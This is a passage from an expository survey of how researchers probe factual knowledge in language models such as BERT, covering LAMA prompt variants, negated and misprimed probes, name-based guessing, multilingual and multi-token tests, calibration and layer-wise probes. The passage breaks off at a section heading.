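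Cao and colleagues also argue that the better prompts fit the test's answers more closely but don't retrieve more facts. They measured how far the distribution of a template's default answers differs from that of LAMA's correct answers, using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The average fell from 12.27 for handwritten prompts to 10.40 for mined ones and 10.27 for AutoPrompt's, while accuracy rose from 30.4% to 39.5% and 40.4%.

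The best example is the relation between people and the city they worked in. Accuracy was 11.0% with "[X] used to work in [Y]" and 40.3% with "[X] was born in [Y]", although the second template is about birthplace. The argument is weaker for citizenship, where the divergence fell from 24.67 to 6.32 when "[X] returned to [Y]" replaced "[X] is [Y] citizen". The old template needs an adjective, while the new one takes a country name. This change brings the default answers closer to LAMA's, but it also lets BERT give facts it may have stored.

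Worked examples have a similar effect. When Cao and colleagues put ten random examples before each question, BERT-large's accuracy rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. They made sure that no example contained the correct answer. *How to Query Language Models?* also tested random examples, but without this precaution.

One test of what BERT had learned from the examples was to rank the correct answer only among candidates of the type the relation calls for, such as cities. With the examples, this rank improved for 33.1% of the facts, got worse for 31.5% and stayed the same for the rest. So the examples helped BERT identify the type of answer, but not the correct answer within that type. Examples are still worth using when measuring knowledge, because an example that clarifies the question without supplying the answer makes the test fairer.

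### Negated prompts and misleading words

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) changed the meaning of LAMA's prompts and checked whether the predictions changed too. For the negated version, they inserted a word such as "not" into each template. BERT-large completed "Birds can [MASK]" with "fly" at a probability of about 61%, and completed "Birds cannot [MASK]" with the same word at about 74%.

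BERT-large's top prediction was the same with and without the negation for 45.0% of the facts in T-REx's many-to-one relations and 54.2% in its many-to-many relations. Its ranking of all candidates changed even less, with a correlation of 0.85 or more in both groups. For capitals, the top predictions matched only 22.7% of the time, and typical completions of "The capital of X is not" were sensible ones such as "known" or "listed".

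BERT's first choice often changes when a question is negated, so negation does affect its answers. But a model that handled negation correctly should almost never repeat the correct answer to the original question. Kassner and Schütze suspect that negated sentences are too rare in ordinary text for BERT to learn what they mean.

They tested this by training BERT-base from scratch on an artificial text about 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". Half of the sentences were negated. BERT learned to complete about 90% of the training sentences correctly, but only 20% of new ones, even though "x is not bad" follows from "x is good". After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. The artificial language is tiny, but the result suggests that predicting hidden words is a poor way to learn negation, even for a model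 that is able to learn it.

Negated prompts provide little evidence about whether BERT has stored a fact. A model that has learned that birds fly but ignores the word "not" would answer "fly" to both a prompt about what birds can do and its negation, and so would a model that has only learned that "birds" and "fly" tend to occur together.

The second test adds a misleading word, which Kassner and Schütze call a misprime. With "Talk? Birds can [MASK]", BERT-large's first choice changed from "fly" to "talk". The researchers used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, and compared four kinds of misprime. For "Munich is located in [MASK]", they were

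- a random word ("Dinosaurs?")
- a correct answer for a different subject ("Somalia?")
- a wrong answer that BERT itself had ranked highly ("Prussia?")
- the same wrong answer, followed by 20 short neutral sentences such as "Good to know."

The table shows the percentage of correct answers that BERT-large lost.

| Facts | Random word | Answer for another subject | BERT's own wrong answer | The same, 20 sentences earlier |
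|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals (T-REx, one-to-one) | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| Birthplaces (Google-RE) | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |

Even with "Dinosaurs?" as the misprime, BERT lost about a fifth of its correct answers in the many-to-one relations. Kassner and Schütze take this sensitivity as a sign that BERT matches patterns between texts rather than recalling facts. But BERT may have stored a fact and still answer incorrectly after a misprime, because a strong clue can outweigh a stored fact.

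The differences between relations are more informative. Capitals are hard to guess from a country's name, and BERT kept about 70% of them against its own strongest wrong answers. Birthplaces are easier to guess, since an Italian name suggests an Italian city, and BERT kept almost none. This would be expected if BERT had stored many capitals but only guessed most birthplaces, though it could also have stored the birthplaces weakly.

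### Help from relevant passages

BERT's sensitivity to nearby words is often useful. In ordinary text, a name that has just appeared is likely to appear again, so a model trained to fill in hidden words should take recent names into account. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) gave BERT-large a passage along with each LAMA question, without further training. The table shows P@1 in percent.

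| Facts | No passage | Passage found by a search system | Passage supplied with LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth dates | 1.4 | 43.1 | 98.1 |
| Google-RE, all | 10.5 | 40.8 | 78.0 |
| T-REx, all | 32.3 | 43.1 | 62.6 |
| SQuAD | 17.4 | 34.3 | 61.7 |

Petroni and colleagues also gave BERT misleading passages, each taken from another question about the same relation with a different answer. For example, a question about one person's birthplace might come with a passage about someone else's. These passages lowered BERT's average score by only 0.5 points, far less than one would expect from the misprimes.

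The reason seems to be that BERT received the question and the passage as two marked segments. Its pre-training had also trained it to predict whether one segment follows the other in the source text. When the researchers ran the passage and the question together as one segment, the misleading passages lowered the score by 12.4 points. With two segments, BERT classified only 10% to 14% of the misleading passages as belonging with the question, compared with about 90% of the passages from the search system. RoBERTa, which was not trained on this task, was easier to mislead. Petroni and colleagues suggest that BERT learned to disregard text that it classifies as unrelated.

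A misprime such as "Talk?" is part of the question, so BERT gets no such signal to ignore it. The format may therefore cause some of the damage in Kassner and Schütze's test. The two tests aren't fully comparable, though, because the misleading passages weren't chosen to contain BERT's strongest wrong answers.

Better scores with a passage are not evidence that BERT has stored the facts. In tests by Cao and colleagues, BERT mainly found the answer in the passage or inferred it from the text. They used the same search method and divided the questions by whether the passage contained the answer. Accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.1% when it did and fell from 25.4% to 23.3% when it did not. Masking the answer in the passages still left an overall gain of about 5 points, but most of this came from passages in which BERT could work out the masked word from the surrounding text.

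### Frequent companions

BERT also tends to predict the object that appears most often with the subject in its training text. Elazar and colleagues measured an overall effect of about 20 points for BERT-large. They also measured the effect for each relation, averaged over 25 versions of BERT-base trained from different random starting values. It was 57.7 points for manufacturers, 57.6 for "capital of" and 50.8 for continents, but only 1.9 for birthplaces and close to zero for occupations.

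Capitals are near the top of this list, although they are among the facts BERT most plausibly knows. The country mentioned most often with a capital is often also the right answer, and BERT gives "France" for Paris even when the prompt's meaning is changed, as in "[X] is not the capital of [Y]". The low figure for birthplaces suggests that BERT rarely just picks the city mentioned most often with a person. Its guesses more likely come from names and default answers.

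Other shortcuts matter most in other relations. For membership of organisations and for musical genres, an answer's chance rose by about 50 points when it was the object that appeared most often with the template's wording. For religion, it rose by 42 points when the exact sentence was in the training text, compared with less than 4 on average.

Two controls support the overall result. In untrained versions of the models, the effect of the term that most often appears with the subject was within half a point of zero. A hypothetical model that always answers correctly would show an effect of only 0.2 points, which makes it less likely that the effect merely reflects correct answers. But the second control is hard to apply to the prompts whose meaning was changed, because the data contain no correct answers for them.

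The shortcuts depend on more than the training text. Elazar and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on the same books and Wikipedia articles as BERT and found the opposite pattern. The word that appears most often with the subject had an effect of 5.8 points, while the word that appears most often with the template had an effect of 16.6 points. They suspect that the models differ because RoBERTa, unlike BERT, has no second training task.

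They consider some guesses reasonable. If a model's training text didn't include Enrico Fermi's birthplace, "Rome" would be a sensible guess because his name is Italian, and it happens to be right. But LAMA's facts come from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text, so they treat guessing on LAMA as a failure to learn. This may be too strict for a fact that the training text states only once.

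How often a subject appears in the training text therefore matters when judging whether a correct answer was a guess. The two 2026 studies mentioned earlier, on Pythia-12B and on scholarly references, both found better recall for more frequent subjects. If two people's names are equally suggestive of the answer, a correct answer about the more obscure person is more likely to be a guess.

### Separating recall from guesswork

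Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, used these findings to sort a model's answers by how it probably reached them. They began with 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, a set of facts that researchers have often used to study where a model stores knowledge. GPT-2 XL completes all of these prompts correctly. Yet 510 of them probably allowed a shortcut, such as a suggestive name, and 365 were about subjects so little known that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact. (The two groups may overlap.)

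Their procedure, PRISM, builds separate sets of examples for each model from seven relations with at least five paraphrased templates each:

- Guesswork is an answer of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, that the model doesn't give consistently when the prompt is reworded.
- Heuristics recall is an answer about an invented person that is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. There is no fact to remember, so the answer must come from a clue such as the name.
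- Exact fact recall is a correct answer that is just as consistent, about a well-known subject, with no clue that the filters can detect. The researchers measured how well known a subject is by the number of visits to its Wikipedia page.

This division shows why consistency alone is weak evidence of knowledge. A model that takes a Korean-sounding name as a sign of Korean citizenship will do so in every paraphrase. For exact recall, 191 facts passed all the tests with GPT-2 XL and 601 with Llama 2 13B. Saynova and colleagues chose strict thresholds to keep doubtful cases out, so these counts are not estimates of how many facts the models know.

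They then compared what happens inside the models, partly with causal tracing. This method scrambles the subject's vectors, restores the original hidden state at one token and one layer, and measures how far the probability of the answer recovers. In exact recall, the middle layers were important, especially their MLP sublayers, which process each token separately. In guesswork and heuristics recall, the late layers were critical at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

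This difference is an average over many examples and may not hold for a single fact, so it may not work as a test of whether a model knows that fact. Activity in the middle layers is also not unique to facts, since causal tracing gave a similar result for ordinary Wikipedia sentences whose next word wasn't a fact. Because the recall examples are about well-known subjects and the heuristics examples are about invented people, part of the difference may reflect how familiar the names are.

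### A model trained without names

Another way to find out how much a model recalls is to train a second one on text that lacks the facts. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) used a program to detect names in the training text and replaced them with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each name kept the same placeholder throughout a document, and numbers and dates stayed as they were. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on the normal text and the other on the anonymised version.

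With 1.7 billion parameters and 2.5 billion tokens of text, the normal model scored 34.7% on LAMA without a passage to read, and the anonymised model scored 3.9%. General damage to the text doesn't explain the difference. Masking random tokens at the same rate lowered the normal model's average on LAMA and SQuAD from 34.1% to 28.7%, while anonymising the names lowered it to 2.9%. The score fell as Cohen and colleagues replaced more names, to 20.9% with half of the detected names replaced and 9.0% with three quarters.

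The normal model's score depends on what it learned in connection with names, which includes much more than facts about individuals. A model trained on placeholders can't learn that Nilsson is a Swedish name, or that Antarctica is a common answer for continents. Cohen and colleagues also anonymised the test questions, so a prompt such as "PERSON74 was born in" doesn't identify a person the model could remember or include a name it could guess from. Even if the model guessed correctly, it would struggle to output "Florence", because a placeholder replaced that word in almost all of its training text.

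Always giving the most common object scores 22.0% on T-REx, so the score of 3.9% shows how much guessing the control removes. Cohen and colleagues report the same average of 2.9% in a further test that left the real names in the questions, but a model whose training data contained few names has little basis for guessing from them.

The gap of about 31 points therefore combines recall with guesses based on names and guesses of common answers, and the experiment can't separate them. A better control would remove the facts but keep the clues, for example by replacing each Swedish person in the training text with a different Swedish person. "Nilsson" would still occur near "Stockholm", but the facts about Tommy Nilsson would be gone. Cohen and colleagues did train a model on text with names swapped at random, but the scores they report for it come from tasks with supporting evidence. Random swaps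 would also break the link between the name Nilsson and Sweden.

### Evidence for a single fact

How much a correct answer tells us about one fact depends on how likely the model was to give it anyway. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds that the fact is stored, after a correct answer = odds before × P(correct | stored) / P(correct | not stored).

Suppose that a stored fact always leads to a correct answer, and call the probability of a correct guess g. The odds then rise by a factor of 1/g. If BERT would say "French" for 60% of people called Jean whatever it knew about them, a correct answer for Jean Marais raises even odds to 1.7 to 1, or a probability of 63%. If the chance of guessing correctly were 2%, the same answer would raise the odds to 50 to 1, or 98%. (Both values of g are invented.)

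Most of the work is therefore in estimating the guessing rate g, and the tests in this section can help. For the claim that a model knows Dante was born in Florence, replacing "Dante" with a blank shows how often the template alone leads the model to answer "Florence". Asking about invented people with similar names, or real ones born elsewhere, shows what the name contributes. The prompt must not contain the answer in an example or a passage.

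A model that only loosely associates Dante with Florence would pass all of these checks. A second question about the same subject, with an answer of the same type, can detect this. Dante died in Ravenna, so a model that answers "Florence" for the birthplace and "Ravenna" for the place of death must have used both the subject and the relation. If it answers "Florence" both times, it may still know the birthplace, but the first answer is much weaker evidence of this because the association alone could have produced it.

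Correct answers to several paraphrases of a question make random guessing less likely, but they can't be treated as independent evidence because the model may rely on the same clue each time. If the model still answers correctly after a misprime (misleading text placed before the question), that suggests its answer has a firm basis. Failing either test is less conclusive than passing it.

For some facts, no number of correct answers is enough to show that the model has stored the fact. For example, g is close to 1 for the question of who makes the Apple Watch, so the answer "Apple" is almost no evidence that the model has stored this fact, even if it has.

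## Longer answers, other languages and other kinds of model

Most of the results so far come from English questions with one-token answers. In *X-FACTR*, Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) point out that more than 75% of the facts in Wikidata include names several tokens long, and that people also ask questions in other languages. They built a LAMA-style test for 23 languages, from English and Chinese to Yoruba and Ilokano, and looked for ways to get longer answers from masked models.

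The test draws up to 1,000 facts for each of 46 relations from T-REx. The templates needed more than translation because many languages change a word's form to fit the subject. Russian, for example, has different forms of "was born" for men and women, so a program uses the person's gender in Wikidata to pick the right one. Native speakers of five of the languages judged an average of 88% of the finished prompts natural and correct.

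### Filling several blanks

A masked model gives a separate set of probabilities for each blank, and the best token for one blank may not fit the best token for the next. Suppose a model has to name an American city in two blanks, and its training text would justify 35% for Los Angeles, 30% for New York and 15% for New Orleans. "New" is then the likeliest first token, at 45%, and "Angeles" the likeliest second one, at 35%. Filling both blanks at once produces "New Angeles". (The percentages are invented, but multilingual BERT made Barack Obama "a United of president by profession" in this way.)

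The number of blanks is a further difficulty. It tells the model how long the answer is, and someone who doesn't know the answer can't supply it. Jiang and colleagues therefore try every length:

1. Put one blank in the prompt.
2. Fill the blanks, either all at once, from left to right, or starting with the blank where the model is most confident. In the last two methods, the model runs again after each token and takes the new token into account.
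3. If desired, refine the answer by masking one of the new tokens and predicting it again, until nothing changes or the procedure reaches a fixed number of steps.
4. Add up the log probabilities of the chosen tokens.
5. Repeat with two blanks, three and so on, up to five for English and ten for most other languages, and keep the answer with the highest total.

Filling in tokens from left to right gives "New York" instead of "New Angeles", since "York" is the most likely token after "New". This still misses the most likely city, Los Angeles, because the method fixes "New" as the first token too early. Beam search reduces the problem by keeping several partial answers at every step.

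A total of log probabilities tends to favour short answers, because every extra token lowers it. Dividing the total by the number of tokens to correct for this lowered accuracy on English from 13.7% to 8.6%. The more elaborate methods can also lower accuracy on short answers. Compared with filling all the blanks at once, beam search raised multilingual BERT's accuracy on longer English answers from 5.6% to 11.1%, but lowered its accuracy on one-token answers from 22.4% to 9.3%. For the language that Enrique Iglesias used, the simple method gives "Spanish", while the best method for longer answers gives "his own words".

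### Strong and weak languages

The table shows how multilingual BERT did in eight of the languages. The shares of one-token answers follow from the paper's counts.

| Language | Facts | One-token answers, % | Accuracy, all blanks at once, % | Accuracy, most confident first, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45,684 | 41 | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| French | 40,240 | 35 | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Vietnamese | 13,642 | 29 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
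| Swahili | 6,834 | 42 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Korean | 16,098 | 12 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Chinese | 23,142 | 1 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Russian | 26,265 | 13 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Japanese | 25,144 | 5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the amount of training text in each language. That can't be the whole explanation, since Swahili has a far smaller Wikipedia than Russian or Japanese and still scores higher. Swahili has many more one-token answers, and it shares the Latin alphabet with English, so the model can often reuse a name's English spelling. The questions also differ between languages, because the test includes a fact in a language only if Wikidata has both names in that language. This probably limits the Swahili questions to better-known people and places.

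Much of the difficulty comes from choosing the length of the answer. When the researchers gave the model the right number of blanks, accuracy rose by 75% on average, although it stayed below 20% in every language they examined. About a quarter of the answers they inspected repeated part of the subject, as in "Malin Reuterwall plays with the Reuterwall team".

Half of the facts that multilingual BERT predicted correctly were correct in only one language. For example, it correctly named Tencent as the developer of the messaging program Tencent QQ in Chinese, but answered "QQ" in English. English and Dutch had the largest overlap, with 34% of their correct answers in common. Further training on Wikipedia sentences that mixed Greek and English names raised accuracy on Greek prompts from 5.0% to 18.4% when English answers also counted. Further training on ordinary sentences raised it to 12.7%.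 Both sets of sentences mention the people and places in the test, so some of the gain may come from new facts in those sentences.

### Why LAMA scores don't rank models

In *CoLAKE*, Sun, Shao and colleagues (2020) ran LAMA with a shared vocabulary of about 18,000 tokens. BERT-base scored 32.5% on T-REx, but RoBERTa-base, which trained on more text, scored only 24.7%. BERT still leads by 23.3% to 17.0% on LAMA-UHN, which leaves out questions where names hint at the answer, so such hints don't explain the gap.

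Sun and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa does worse than BERT because its vocabulary is larger and builds words from different pieces. *Enhancing Multilingual Language Model with Massive Multilingual Knowledge Triples* (2021) notes that XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, similarly does much worse than multilingual BERT on X-FACTR. It suggests that this is because XLM-R has a larger vocabulary (250,000 tokens against 120,000) and was trained on general web text instead of Wikipedia.

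The vocabularies differ greatly in how they treat names. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, found that RoBERTa splits 88% of 194 country names, while the case-sensitive version of BERT splits 32%. A test limited to RoBERTa's one-token answers would lose an average of 63% of the facts in each LAMA relation, and every fact about musical instruments. Restricting answers to the shared vocabulary gives both models the same remaining questions, but a single blank may suit BERT better, because it has learned to fill one with far more names.

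### One sentence for each candidate

BEAR avoids blanks altogether. Wiland and colleagues write out a full sentence for every candidate answer and let the model compare the sentences. For a left-to-right model, the score of a sentence x with tokens x₁, x₂, … is

log P(x) = Σ log P(x_t | the tokens before x_t),

and the candidate whose sentence has the highest score is the model's answer. A candidate can have any number of tokens, and it can stand anywhere in the sentence.

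Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Uganda?" The words "The capital of Uganda is" have the same log probability in every sentence that begins with them, say −14.0 for five tokens. All values in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Log probabilities of its tokens and the full stop | Total for the sentence | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala | −1.2, −0.1, −0.3 | −15.6 | −1.95 |
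| Buenos Aires | −6.8, −0.1, −0.4 | −21.3 | −2.66 |
| Bandar Seri Begawan | −6.0, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0.0, −0.3 | −20.7 | −1.88 |

Kampala has the highest total, but Bandar Seri Begawan, the capital of Brunei, has the highest average. That name is very unlikely after "Uganda is", but once its first token is in place the remaining tokens are almost certain, which raises the average. Averages also mostly gave worse results than totals in the experiments.

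A masked model doesn't assign a probability to a whole sentence, so BEAR uses the pseudo log-likelihood instead. The model predicts each token in turn with the rest of the sentence visible, and BEAR adds up the log probabilities. This makes long words look too likely, because the "Kam" in "Kampala" is easy to guess when "pala" is visible. BEAR therefore also masks any later tokens of the same word. Later words stay visible, however, so "Buenos" is still easier to guess when "Aires" follows it. The method is also slow, since it needs one run of the model for every token of every candidate sentence.

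The test has 7,731 facts from 60 relations, with three templates each. Within a relation, every answer is correct equally often, as in WIKI-UNI. Wiland and colleagues also removed subjects whose names contain the answer and preferred subjects with Wikipedia pages in several languages. The table shows some of their results for 22 models.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
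| Random choice | – | – | 4.7 |
| GPT-2 | left-to-right | 137 million | 13.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | masked | 125 million | 16.4 |
| BERT-base | masked | 109 million | 18.4 |
| BERT-large | masked | 335 million | 19.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | masked | 355 million | 21.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | left-to-right | 1.6 billion | 26.2 |
| OPT 30B | left-to-right | 30 billion | 47.9 |
| Gemma 2B | left-to-right | 2 billion | 51.5 |
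| Llama 2 13B | left-to-right | 13 billion | 66.9 |

BERT-base's lead over RoBERTa-base shrinks from 7.8 points on LAMA to 2.0, and RoBERTa-large overtakes BERT-large. The two tests use different facts, so the scoring method may not explain the whole change, but the large gap on LAMA clearly didn't measure how much the two models know. Masked models do slightly better than left-to-right models of the same size. Gemma 2B, from 2024, beats a 2022 model with fifteen times as many parameters.

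BEAR results can still depend on how a prompt is worded. BERT-base lost about 80% of its accuracy on capitals when the prompt used "has its governmental seat in" instead of "The capital of", while the Llama 2 models lost none.

Choosing from a list is also easier than producing an answer. The model doesn't have to generate "Kampala" or even work out that the answer should be a city. It can succeed by elimination if it associates the other candidates strongly enough with other countries. Because the right answer is always on the list, the test doesn't show what the model would generate without one. A model that gets 67% on BEAR might give a wrong capital in conversation far more often than that score suggests.

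### Whether the model's confidence fits its accuracy

The sentence scores can also indicate how confident a model is. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, January 2026) added a test of calibration to BEAR and applied it to 21 left-to-right and 8 masked models with up to 12 billion parameters.

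Their simplest measure turns the totals ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K of the K candidate sentences into probabilities and takes the highest:

confidence = max over i of exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j).

In the Uganda example, Kampala gets a probability of 99.1%. A variant, the margin, subtracts the second-best candidate's 0.6%, which leaves 98.5%. Both measures use a single template.

Another group of measures tests whether the answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded. The best one uses five templates, adds up the confidence from those that produce the final answer, and divides by five. If four templates choose Kampala with 99%, 90%, 80% and 70% confidence, and the fifth chooses another city, the result is 339/5, or about 68%. The researchers also add words such as "possibly" and "certainly", or "I'm 50% confident that", to the sentence to see how they affect the first measure.

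To measure calibration, Kissling and colleagues sort a model's answers by confidence into 20 groups of equal size and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The table gives this error in percentage points, and lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy, % | Error, one template | Error, margin | Error, five templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.1 | 45.4 | 29.5 | 21.8 |
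| RoBERTa-large | 21.1 | 44.1 | 29.1 | 14.4 |
| OPT 125M | 15.6 | 29.9 | 15.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 62.4 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-trained | 53.9 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, instruction-trained | 51.0 | 11.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

Most models are overconfident, and masked models are much worse than left-to-right models with similar accuracy. The researchers attribute this gap to the pseudo log-likelihood, which is good enough for ranking sentences but isn't a real probability. BERT's error therefore reflects the scoring method as much as the model itself.

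The margin is never higher than the plain confidence, so it was bound to help overconfident models. The advantage of using five templates also calls for some caution. As the paper describes the procedure, when templates disagree, the final answer is the one given with the lowest confidence. Such answers are often wrong and have low scores, which makes good calibration easier. The single-template measures are evaluated on a different set of answers.

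The word "possibly" reduced overconfidence more reliably than a phrase such as "I'm 0% confident", but in two instruction-trained Gemma models "certainly" reduced it too. The errors also depend on the number of candidate answers, especially in small models. Kissling and colleagues don't expect the measured values to apply to questions without a list of candidates.

### Removing facts from one language

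X-FACTR showed that a model's correct answers differ between languages, but not where the model had learned them. A correct answer in Persian might come from Persian text, English text or a guess. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* by controlling the training text. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text from which they had removed certain facts. If the model could still give those facts in Persian, it had probably learned them from English.

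The test covers 500 facts, each with one correct answer and four wrong ones. In the hard version, the wrong answers are close to the right one, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. Oji and colleagues score each answer as a full sentence, as in BEAR, but average the score per token. The table shows accuracy in percent on the hard version. The last two columns split the facts by whether the same model got them right in English.

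| Persian training text | All facts in Persian | Right in English | Wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Complete | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| No sentence with both subject and object | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| No sentence with the subject | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Subject only in neutral sentences | 28.0 | 35.6 | 19.7 |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |

Removing every sentence that names the subject lowered accuracy by 14 points, but removing almost as much text at random while keeping the facts didn't lower it. Deleting only the sentences that name both the subject and the object removed too little, probably because a text can state a fact across two sentences.

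Without any Persian sentence about the subject, the model was right 39.9% of the time on facts it got right in English and 24.4% on the others. This 15.5-point gap is evidence that some knowledge transferred, because the gap for the English-only model is 3.4 points. If the model guesses correctly 24.4% of the time, about a fifth of the facts it got right in English transferred (15.5/75.6). Some of its correct English answers were also lucky guesses, so the transfer rate for facts it had actually learned in English may be higher.

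How often a subject appears in the English text made a large difference. Globally known subjects appear a median of 196,000 times, and Persian subjects 284 times. On facts the model got right in English, its accuracy in Persian was 41.5% for globally known subjects and 25.0% for Persian subjects. With wrong answers drawn at random, accuracy on the Persian subjects was higher, at 55.2%, presumably because an Iranian name is enough to rule out most foreign cities.

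The experiment may make transfer look rarer than it is because Persian uses a different script, and a model trained without Einstein's name in Persian may not link the name to him. The neutral sentences restored the name but contained nothing to identify him, so they couldn't solve this problem. Results might also differ for larger models or for languages that share an alphabet.

### Open questions without sources

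Researchers now often test chat models by asking a question and judging the written answer. In a closed-book test, the model has no documents or search tool, so it must answer from its parameters. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this format for ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree. For example, some sources say Mother Teresa was born on August 26, 1910, and others say August 27.

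The prompt tells the model to use only what it already knows, to give every value it remembers if sources differ, and to admit ignorance instead of guessing. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then compares the response with the accepted answers:

- Complete recall means that the response contains all of them and no contradictory value.
- Partial recall means that it contains at least one but not all, again without a contradictory value.
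- Failed recall means that it contains none, or that it endorses a wrong value.

For the question about Mother Teresa, "August 26" is a partial answer, "August 26, though some sources say August 27" is complete, and "August 26 or 29" fails. Of the 32 models, 18 gave a complete answer, 13 gave a partial one, and one failed. The table shows overall results in percent.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
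|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.38 | 45.25 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.37 | 47.44 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.97 | 52.19 | 2.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.15 | 50.46 | 5.39 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 32.27 | 59.23 | 8.50 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.65 | 17.00 | 81.35 |

The best models almost always gave at least one accepted answer. Pan and colleagues interpret the high partial scores as "epistemic myopia", meaning that models retain the dominant account and lose the other. There is some support for this, because complete recall was more common when more documents in a web collection contained the rarer account. However, the collection is only a stand-in for the models' real training data.

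A partial answer isn't always a failure of memory, though. Some disagreements between sources have an innocent explanation, such as August 27 being the date of Mother Teresa's baptism. Others come from an error in one source. For example, one report said that an Italian court had sentenced the designers Dolce and Gabbana to jail, and another said that the sentence was suspended. A model that gives only the true version gets partial credit. The sum of complete and partial recall is the closer equivalent to what LAMA tested, which was whether a model can produce a correct answer at all.

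The judge seems reliable enough for these comparisons. Three human annotators agreed with it on 90% to 93% of the answers from four models, and the complete-recall rates based on their labels differed from the judge's by 1.4 points on average. It is a slight concern that the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, also generated the questions and was one of the models tested, although it didn't get the top score.

### Instruction training and reasoning

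Instruction training teaches chat models to respond to requests, so their scores depend on how they respond as well as on what they have stored. On ElephantBench, a model that has stored both dates but tends to give one clear answer gets only partial credit. A model that follows the prompt and answers that it doesn't know fails, just like one that makes up a date, so a cautious model can appear to have stored less than one that guesses.

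Scoring ready-made sentences avoids these habits but may underestimate what instruction-trained models know. Instruction training changes the probabilities a model gives to text, and a bare sentence such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" doesn't look like a reply to a user. In the BEAR results, the instruction-trained Gemma 3 12B scored 8.5 points below the older and smaller Gemma 7B, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show that instruction training caused the drop, but the lower score isn't enough to conclude that the newer model knows fewer facts.

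Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's complete recall by 14 points, from about 31% to 45%. Reasoning does not change the model's parameters, so the model had either stored the additional answers without giving them or inferred them from other facts. If it recalls that someone died in 1950 at the age of 47, it can narrow the year of birth to 1902 or 1903 without having stored it. A score with reasoning therefore measures what a model can recall and infer over several steps, while BERT had to fill its blank in one.

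Reasoning can also remove a correct answer. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5 2B gave a complete answer about Frederick Douglass's year of birth: 1818, with a note that some sources give 1817. With reasoning, it gave only 1818 and called that the generally accepted year. The model had evidently stored 1817 too, but the second answer alone would have suggested otherwise.

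## What the inner layers hold that the output does not show

A model that answers wrongly may still hold the fact, because the output layer uses only the last hidden state, and earlier layers may contain information that never reaches the output. Researchers have looked for such factual and numerical information, usually by training a probe and comparing its answers with the model's own.

### Facts in BERT's middle layers

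LAMA takes BERT's answers from the last layer because BERT's prediction head was trained to interpret only that layer's vectors. Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020), in *BERTnesia*, trained a new prediction head for each of the 12 layers of BERT-base. Each head started as a copy of BERT's own, with about 24 million parameters, and learned to predict masked words in Wikipedia passages from its layer's vectors while BERT itself stayed frozen. The researchers could then test every layer on LAMA's questions.

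For "Rocky Balboa was born in [MASK]", the head on layer 10 ranks the right answer, "Philadelphia", first, but at the last layer it ranks 26th. On T-REx, the last layer missed 18% of the facts found in the model, and on the other parts of LAMA it missed about a third.

Most facts become easier to retrieve towards the end of the network. Average accuracy on T-REx rose with each layer, fastest after layer 8. Official languages could be retrieved only from the last two layers. But accuracy on membership of organisations fell in the last layers.

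The 18% probably overstates the loss. The paper's formula takes the score of the best single layer, but on T-REx that is the last layer, so the formula would give no loss. The figure seems to count a fact as found if any layer gets it right. This gives BERT twelve chances per question, so some answers may be right by luck, as can happen when many wordings of a prompt are tried. The heads could also learn common answers from their own training text. Running the same procedure on a BERT with random parameters would show how much the heads contribute.

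Testing each layer is more informative for models that were trained further on another task. In a BERT trained to answer SQuAD questions, 43% of T-REx relations were easier to retrieve from a middle layer than from the last one, compared with 7% in the original BERT. The models that Wallat and colleagues compared scored about the same up to layer 6. Further training therefore seems to have changed mainly the later layers, so testing only the last layer would overstate how much factual knowledge the model had lost.

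### Comparing 5.7 × 10² with 580

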